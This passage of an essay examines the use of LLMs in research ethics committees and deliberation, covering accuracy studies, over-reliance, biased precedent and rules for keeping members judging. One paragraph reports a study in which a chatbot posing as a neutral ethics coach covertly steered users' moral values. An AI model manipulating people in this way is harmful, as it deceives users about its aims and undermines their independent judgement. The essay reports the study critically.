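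That is surely right for an anonymous survey about parking, but the category determines whether the lay member and the outsider will ever discuss the study. The proposal about children's beauty videos was exempt after the institution's staff checked the precautions. The exemption may have been correct under the rules, since the videos were public, but both ethicists thought the children's vulnerability needed attention. A tool that wrongly exempts a study prevents the people who were supposed to judge it from doing so, whereas wrongly sending a study to the full board wastes an hour of the board's time.

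### What the tests measured

Most tests have covered the top of the table. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* compared how well three LLMs checked participant information sheets, the documents that tell people what a study involves, against the Health Research Authority's standards. It used six UK trial applications and 32 set questions, and two blinded reviewers rated the answers.

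| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ChatGPT-4o | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average processing time (minutes) | 7.17 | 13.58 | 23.25 |
| Answers rated "very good" | 77.6% | 56.7% | 45.2% |

Claude was also the most accurate, found the most departures from the guidance and invented the least. The gaps between the models are big enough that a review office shouldn't just use whichever assistant comes with its software. These figures compare the models only with one another, so they don't show how many faults an experienced administrator would have found in the same sheets.

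In Japan, Fukataki and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract the main points from a research protocol and a consent form. The documents were mock review materials from the health ministry's website, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Ethical review of clinical research with generative AI* (2024). Each model did each task ten times. GPT-4o fully captured the study's aims and background in 80% of its attempts and GPT-4 in 30%. Their other attempts were partly right. Both models scored 100% on the study's design, risks and benefits.

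A score of 80% means that the model succeeded in eight of ten attempts at the same document, so it does not show how often the model would succeed across different documents. A single assessor marked the results, and Fukataki and colleagues did not compare the model with a human board. They say they were testing extraction, not judgement.

One of their results nevertheless shows how close the two are. With carefully written instructions, GPT-4o always listed the same two benefits to participants, closer follow-up care and more treatment options. With ordinary instructions, it listed between three and eight. The extra ones included protection of personal information and compensation for health risks, which are safeguards that participants are owed anyway. A board that counted them as benefits would be more inclined to accept the risks. Someone who had asked only for a summary would therefore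 have changed what the board weighed against those risks.

Few tests involve tasks closer to moral judgement. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an early study in which four LLMs each found several of the ethical issues in seven cases but missed some important ones. The models in all these tests are now old, and current ones would almost certainly extract facts more reliably. It is less clear that they would be better at noticing what is missing from an application.

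None of these tests involved a working committee deciding a live application, which is the kind of pilot that Porsdam Mann and colleagues call for. Some review offices have nonetheless begun introducing AI for clerical work. Since June 2025, researchers at Appalachian State University have been able to upload a draft application and get comments on its clarity, its inconsistencies and whether it might be exempt. The university tells them that the tool does not replace the board's review. The University of California, San Francisco, is working with the software company Huron on a similar check for its application system, according to UC Tech's *AI your IRB* (2025).

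Appalachian State could produce useful evidence with little effort. More than 80% of the applications it receives in a year need some editing, so its office could check whether that share is lower among researchers who use the tool. It could also count how often the tool suggests an exemption that the board then refuses.

### Too few reviewers

Ethics committees are under strain. UK committees, whose reviewers are volunteers, gave a final opinion on 3,990 studies in 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026). The committees must give a first answer within 30 days of receiving a valid application. Many American review offices are small, and Seah told Kusterbeck that some are "quite literally, an office of one". While researchers wait for a decision, they cannot recruit participants and they use up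 grant money.

How much AI would speed up ethics review depends on what causes the delays. Porsdam Mann and colleagues blame thin funding, incomplete applications, slow replies from researchers and unclear letters from boards. A screening tool should help with the incomplete applications, and an LLM could probably improve the letters. Neither would help much when the researcher and the board disagree about which safeguards a study needs. Seah adds that a delay is justified if the tool causes it by finding a real problem the board used to overlook.

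Boards are also inconsistent. One may send a study to its full membership while another exempts a very similar one, and they may not give reasons that anyone could compare. Chat-IRB could help a board treat similar cases the same way over the years. But developers would tune each model to its own board, which might preserve the differences between boards. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that Chat-IRB may not produce uniformity in social research, where risks such as damage to reputation are hard to measure. Women in two cities who took part in the interview study could still get different protection.

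The case for AI is more urgent where there is hardly any ethics review. Grohmann (2025) writes that researchers in the social sciences and humanities lack suitable ethics support in parts of Europe and in low- and middle-income countries, and presents an AI system, EthicAlly, to help fill the gap. Seah argues in a separate article that Chat-IRB could build capacity in poorer countries and protect them against "ethics dumping", in which researchers take a study abroad because oversight there is weaker.

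A fallible tool may well be better than no competent review. But Chat-IRB depends on a good archive of past decisions, which a new committee doesn't have. It would have to borrow one from elsewhere, along with that place's ideas about acceptable risk and proper consent. Porsdam Mann and colleagues themselves stress that these vary with local culture, education and income. An inexperienced committee would also find it hardest to tell when the borrowed advice didn't fit.

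### Borrowed expertise and old mistakes

Over-reliance on AI may be a worse problem for research ethics boards than for hospital doctors. Seah points out that a doctor can draw on years of medical training to question a doubtful treatment recommendation. A research ethics board typically consists of clinicians, scientists, lawyers, religious leaders and lay people, and many boards have no trained ethicist. A short compulsory course does not make up for that, so members may be unable to find the weak step in a fluent ethical argument.

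This leads Seah to ask whether a board with little expertise might be right to defer, to some degree, to a system that proved accurate and reliable at ethical analysis. But there is still no agreed measure of that reliability, and members contribute more than ethical theory. The refuge worker, for example, can see that the leaflet is dangerous without having to win an argument about autonomy. Seah also suggests that institutions should examine their boards' expertise. Where it is lacking, hiring an ethicist would be a more direct remedy than deferring to software.

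Checking new proposals against past decisions could also perpetuate bad practice. Suppose a hospital's board has for twenty years let researchers exclude pregnant women from drug trials without giving a reason. A model trained on its records would learn to treat the exclusion as normal, and the consistency check might flag a careful trial that included pregnant women as a departure from precedent. UK policy, by contrast, asks committees to look out for exclusions that nobody has justified, including those based on pregnancy.

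Porsdam Mann and colleagues recognise that the records may contain blind spots, and they recommend audits and corrections. Seah prefers to call past decisions "summaries" instead of "precedents", so that boards feel free to depart from mistaken ones. He would label biased decisions as biased for both the software and its users. He also makes the fair point in favour of AI that developers can test a model, retrain it and test it again, whereas people who learn that they are biased often stay biased.

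Someone has to recognise the biased decisions to mark them, and the records will not always help. Porsdam Mann and colleagues complain that boards often fail to document their reasons properly. Yet they also hope that training on past reviews will partly make up for a model's lack of empathy and judgement, because those reviews contain examples of both. A letter that says only "approved with minor changes" contains no such examples, so a model can learn from it what a board tends to decide, but not the board's reasons.

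Commercial review boards in the United States also have a financial motive to work quickly, because they charge fees and sponsors can switch to a faster board. Seah expects these boards to adopt generative AI first because they have the means to build it quickly. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports critics' fear that the boards will put efficiency ahead of thoroughness. The UK bans fees for ethics review, which removes this financial motive.

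The companies say that people will stay in charge. Two executives of Advarra, which sells ethics reviews, helped write a journal article that calls for guidelines on AI in research oversight. In Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026), one of them says that humans must always be the final decision-makers. The article does warn about over-reliance and weakened accountability. But a board that approves thirty studies in a morning by relying on AI reports is still the final decision-maker. Commercial pressure would mainly affect how long members spend on each study, and a promise about who decides doesn't address that.

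### Rules still to be written

Germany's medical ethics committees discussed AI at their association's annual meeting in Berlin on 12 November 2026. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that those present agreed that AI can support committees in both administration and the review of studies, and that responsibility for the decisions must stay with people. Georg Schmidt, who chairs the association, expects AI to change the committees' work substantially in the coming years and wants them to help shape that change. The committees plan to write their own guidelines and to hold further meetings about them.

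Regulators elsewhere have concentrated on other questions. In its plan for 2026 to 2028, the Health Research Authority promises to clarify how researchers may use AI, for example to write protocols, and to prepare committee members to review studies that involve AI. The plan does not cover whether members may themselves use AI to review studies.

In the United States, the federal office that oversees the protection of research participants has lost staff, including its director, and the health department dissolved the committee that advised on those protections. A successor committee has formed, but its first project is about how institutions administer oversight, according to JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP*. Universities and professional bodies are making their own arrangements. Harvard Catalyst's *Educational Resources* include a guide to adding an AI expert to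 an ethics board, partly to advise on whether, when and how the board should use AI tools. The association that accredits American boards has held a webinar on the subject.

The German committees' principle that humans remain responsible would allow software to do every task in the table, from finding a missing form to weighing the risks, as long as a person signed the result. The committees will have to specify in their guidelines which of those tasks they may hand over, and whether software may ever decide that a study does not need a meeting.

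## Arrangements that keep people judging

A committee that keeps the moral tasks for itself still has to make sure its members do them. Developers can help by building AI systems that leave people to weigh the reasons, and committees can adopt rules for using whatever system they have.

### Questions instead of answers

An AI system can question people about their views before they meet, then stay out of the meeting. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some people to work, study or volunteer to keep public health insurance, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

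Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, writing alone or watching an unrelated video. The chatbot conversation and the writing exercise both covered what people thought and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might argue. The researchers instructed the chatbot not to persuade or praise anyone. The groups then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, with no AI involved.

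Li and colleagues measured the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, a scoring scheme for political debate. Its seven parts cover engagement with the conversation, how fully people justify their views, what kind of reasons they give, respect for groups, for other people's demands and for counterarguments, and efforts to build agreement. An LLM scored each relevant message on all seven, and a group's score was the average total. A message like "I'm against it" scores low. In one high-scoring message, a participant accepted that facial recognition has advantages, objected that live scanning catches too many people, and suggested searches with a warrant after a crime.

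Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. About 62% of the chatbot groups therefore scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. The gain was modest, but it took only seven minutes. It appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start, where it rose to 0.38.

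The experiment does not show that the chatbot leads to better decisions, because the groups made none and the index does not measure whether people's claims are true. The same LLM, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the messages, so the scores may be biased towards a style of argument the chatbot had encouraged. A second LLM and a human check of 108 messages supported the scores. Everyone in a group had also prepared in the same way, which cannot be guaranteed in a committee.

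Questions can steer people too. Before the discussion, 13.8% of the chatbot users changed sides, compared with 6.4% of those who watched the video. By the end, opinions had moved in the same direction and by about the same amount in all three conditions, so Li and colleagues found no sign of systematic steering.

A chatbot that presents itself as neutral may have been instructed to steer its users. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" while using questions and comparisons to push people's moral ratings in a direction it never stated. A committee should therefore be able to read a chatbot's instructions, and someone should check whether members' views tend to move one way after they use it.

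Such systems are modelled on Socratic questioning, in which a teacher asks questions instead of supplying answers. *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025), a plan for testing an AI tutor, includes questions such as "What do you mean by?" and "What are you assuming?" In a hospital, these could lead a committee member who calls a treatment futile to explain whether she thinks it cannot work or that the result would not be worth having.

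An AI system can also ask questions during a meeting. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), LLM participants joined students' ethics discussions. One student said they asked questions that people avoid because they seem too obvious. Another said they began to wonder whether each solution would satisfy the agent focused on care ethics, because it brought up marginalised people so consistently. This kept the concern in view, but a solution should satisfy the people it affects rather than the agent.

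Some AI moral advisers give a conclusion but also set out the case against it. Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe one that uses five LLMs. It makes an initial judgement, gathers principles and counterarguments from different models, and revises the judgement in response. They ran four versions 500 times each, and the versions with several LLMs scored higher for justifying their advice. But the system's own models did the scoring, and Kim and Ahn say any benefit to human judgement is still a hypothesis.

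### Disagreement without a verdict

Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) designed KITA AI for policymakers, who receive a map of the disagreement and have to decide for themselves. Unlike the Habermas Machine, which always produces a winning statement, KITA AI can report that there isn't one.

An LLM first suggests who a policy would affect and gives each person a background and a set of values. LLM agents then debate in the roles of these people. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and the software treats an unanswered objection as conceded. A proposal survives only if the agents resolve the arguments that contradict it. The final report evaluates each proposal against several standards, such as the UN's development goals, and explains any remaining disagreement.

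An obvious objection to KITA AI is that its stakeholders are simulated. If the hospital had used it to assess the plan to send patients home early, it might have generated a worried relative, but it could not have revealed that nobody answered the emergency number. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the debates carry the biases of the underlying LLMs and are no substitute for consulting the population, and that later stages cannot restore a stakeholder missing from the original list.

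Even the amount of disagreement may depend on the software. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), simulated stakeholders reached full consensus in 6% of debates when they had to choose from a fixed list of actions. When a moderator combined their positions into a proposal and showed it to them, consensus rose to 95%. A policymaker would get a very different idea of how divided the public was depending on which result they read.

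*EJAI* (2026), a system for disputes about data centres, simulates a disagreement between two invented characters, giving both the same documents as evidence. The second character responds to the first, and a table sets out their exchange. Readers can check the documents, which makes the table more useful than a debate without sources, but the characters cannot report anything the documents leave out.

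KITA AI's designers have demonstrated the software but have not reported testing whether it improves policymakers' decisions. For now, the software seems best suited to preparing a consultation. Organisers could use its list of stakeholders to decide whom to invite, then ask those people who is missing.

### Practice at finding common ground

Agora uses recordings of real people to teach users to write proposals that others can accept. An AI interviewed 90 Americans about their lives and their views on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. A user drafts a policy, and an LLM predicts how strongly each interviewee would support it. The user can then click on an interviewee, hear a clip of them speaking for up to 90 seconds, and revise the draft.

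*Agora* reports a trial with 44 students. Some used the full system, which let them hear the voices, while the others saw only the distribution of predicted support. Students with the full system rated their understanding of other people higher. Their proposals also acknowledged opposing views more often, scoring 0.59 compared with 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences in how specific and well justified the proposals were could have been due to chance.

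Both groups nevertheless raised predicted support from about 50% to 70–75%. One student without access to the voices admitted "trying to convolute the statement" to win support. Vague wording can therefore earn a high score, and the researchers made it more tempting by offering a $50 bonus for the most popular proposals.

The predictions are also a weakness. They matched 82% of the interviewees' own votes on two initial policies, but this does not show how accurate they are for the many new versions users write. The students also did not negotiate with real opponents afterwards, so the trial cannot show whether the skill carries over. A training course for new committee members could test this by having them practise with Agora and then discuss an unfamiliar case together.

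### AI around human meetings

In Camden, a London borough, people did the deliberating themselves, with software to support them. The project was the first trial of Waves, a model developed by the think tank Demos and its partners that alternates between large online consultations and a small panel. Its subject was adult social care, which includes help for older and disabled people. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes the four phases:

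| Phase | Who took part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1,200 residents | Said what would matter most if they or a relative needed care |
| 2 | 41 residents chosen by lot | Heard experts, ranked priorities and proposed actions |
| 3 | More than 550 residents | Commented on the results so far |
| 4 | 30 of the 41 | Agreed what to expect of individuals, communities, care workers, the council and the government |

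The organisers drew the panel by lottery from nearly 800 people who had taken part in the first phase and wanted to do more. They could balance the panel by age or ethnicity, but they could not include people who had ignored the original invitation.

In the second phase, the panel used an audio platform that prompted people who had not spoken and was intended to reduce the need for facilitators. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, one of the organisers recalls that some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Between 83% and 93% of participants felt able to share their views, though one participant noticed that two others "hardly said a word". The organiser concluded that people needed to see one another on video to form relationships, and remained undecided about doing without human facilitators.

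Camden Council was more critical, reporting that the platform still needed some human facilitation and that people had to check its AI analysis. Participants had to rank 71 ideas in ten-minute rounds, each seeing only some of them, and the council considers the result premature. It also left out the platform's predictions of where residents would agree, because the supplier had not resolved technical questions about them. Hardly anyone used a separate AI tool that drew on trusted documents to answer questions.

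For the last phase, the organisers went back to ordinary video calls. Over 12 hours, the panel drafted and revised its expectations, which won between 83% and 97% support, above the 73% threshold the panel had set for consensus. Afterwards, 93% thought the outcome fairly reflected the discussion.

The trial is therefore better evidence for alternating between large and small groups than for AI. It had no comparison group, and its most successful phase used the least technology. In *We Care* (2026), a report to its cabinet, Camden Council credits outreach through local organisations for the large turnout and says it still prefers meetings that are at least partly in person. The council asked the cabinet to note the panel's expectations, not to adopt them, and plans to use them in a new care strategy due for approval in 2027.

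The delivery budget was £31,500 excluding staff time, so it does not show whether Waves is cheaper than an ordinary citizens' assembly. A second trial, on where to build about 12,000 homes, reached its third phase in July 2026, according to South Staffordshire Council's *Shaping South Staffordshire*.

### Four rules for a committee

A committee that already has an AI adviser cannot redesign it, but it can control when and how members use it.

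Each member writes down a provisional answer and the main reason for it before seeing the AI's output. This gives members a chance to judge the case without the AI's conclusion influencing them.

A study of a clinical decision aid gives some support to the rule that people should record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. The rule therefore seems to make people more independent without making them better at recognising good advice.

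People's opinions can also harden when they write alone. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who wrote about their views alone took slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video, and their discussions were no better. Most differences between the conditions disappeared after discussion, so a committee should treat members' first views as a starting point and not ask members to defend them.

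Recording members' first views also makes deference measurable. Suppose a member's first view differs from the AI recommendation in 20 cases over a year, and she adopts the recommendation in 18 of them. She may have learned something each time, but the chair has reason to ask what changed her mind. Without the first views, the record would show only that she agreed with the AI in those 18 cases.

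**Consulting more than one model.** Mitsuyama and colleagues found disagreements between LLMs, which suggests that a second model will sometimes reveal that a confident answer is open to dispute. Their study does not show that committees make better decisions as a result. Members should use the second model to look for disagreements, not as confirmation or an extra vote.

In one arrangement, members close the AI output after deciding and explain the decision in their own words. In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, advice was about as influential without an argument as with one, which suggests that someone can accept a conclusion without relying on the reasons that came with it. But neither that experiment nor the one by Li and colleagues involved writing up a group decision, so the case for this arrangement rests mainly on the argument that members must be able to answer for what they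 decide.

Requiring written reasons may also put some members at a disadvantage. A lay member or someone writing in a second language might have good reasons but struggle to express them in writing. These members could dictate their reasons to a colleague, as long as the colleague records what they say without improving the argument.

**A committee can log overrides**, which are decisions that depart from the AI recommendation. Recording how often they happen and why helps the committee find mistakes that the system keeps making. But if members must give a reason only when they reject a recommendation, accepting it becomes the easier choice, so the log should also require a reason for accepting one. Such a log would give a reviewer a starting point, but it would not by itself show whether members had thought about the case. None of the experiments described here tested one.

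The rules can make an AI system less pleasant to use. The radiologists who had to answer first found the AI's advice less useful. Enríquez and colleagues warn that people may prefer validation to challenge, so a hospital should not judge these rules by whether staff like them.

### One meeting under the rules

Suppose the committee considering the man on a ventilator has eight members and adopts all four rules. Before the meeting, an administrator gives two LLMs the same description of the case, including that the man told his wife he wanted every chance. The description leaves out the staff's opinions so that the LLMs can't simply agree with them.

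The doctor presents the case and the wife speaks. Members then write down their first views. Five would stop treatment, two would continue and one is undecided. The chair hands out the AI reports only after this. The first recommends stopping because patients like this almost never recover. The second puts the chance of recovery at one in eight and recommends continuing for two weeks before reviewing the case.

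The doctor checks the research and confirms the second figure. One member had written "no chance of recovery" as her main reason for stopping, so she has to reconsider. Another still favours stopping because he thinks the likely disability would be worse for this patient than death. The wife disagrees and describes how her husband adapted after an earlier illness. After discussion, six members support the two-week trial and two oppose it.

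Everyone puts the AI reports away and writes down their reasons. One member writes only that the second report was convincing. The chair asks what convinced her, and she explains that the man's wish to be given every chance carries more weight now that he has a real one. The log records the error in the first report, the source of the correct figure, who changed their mind and why two members dissented.

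The times below are assumptions, but they give an idea of the cost.

| Step | Ordinary meeting (minutes) | Under the rules (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the doctor and the wife | 15 | 15 |
| Write first views | 0 | 4 |
| Read two AI reports | 0 | 10 |
| Discuss the case | 25 | 25 |
| Write reasons unaided | 0 | 8 |
| Vote and complete the record | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 45 | 70 |

The extra 25 minutes come to 3 hours and 20 minutes across eight members, plus the administrator's preparation. Because AI made this meeting longer, a hospital could not justify using it here to save time. The hospital would have to show that the reports included points the members would have missed. In this case, one report contained a serious error, and a member could have looked up the recovery rate without either report.

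An extra 25 minutes is worth spending on a decision about whether a man lives or dies, if the reports help. But the same rules would add twelve and a half hours to the work of a board that reviews thirty studies in a morning. The board could apply them to studies that raise hard questions and to a few others picked at random, without telling members in advance which ones.
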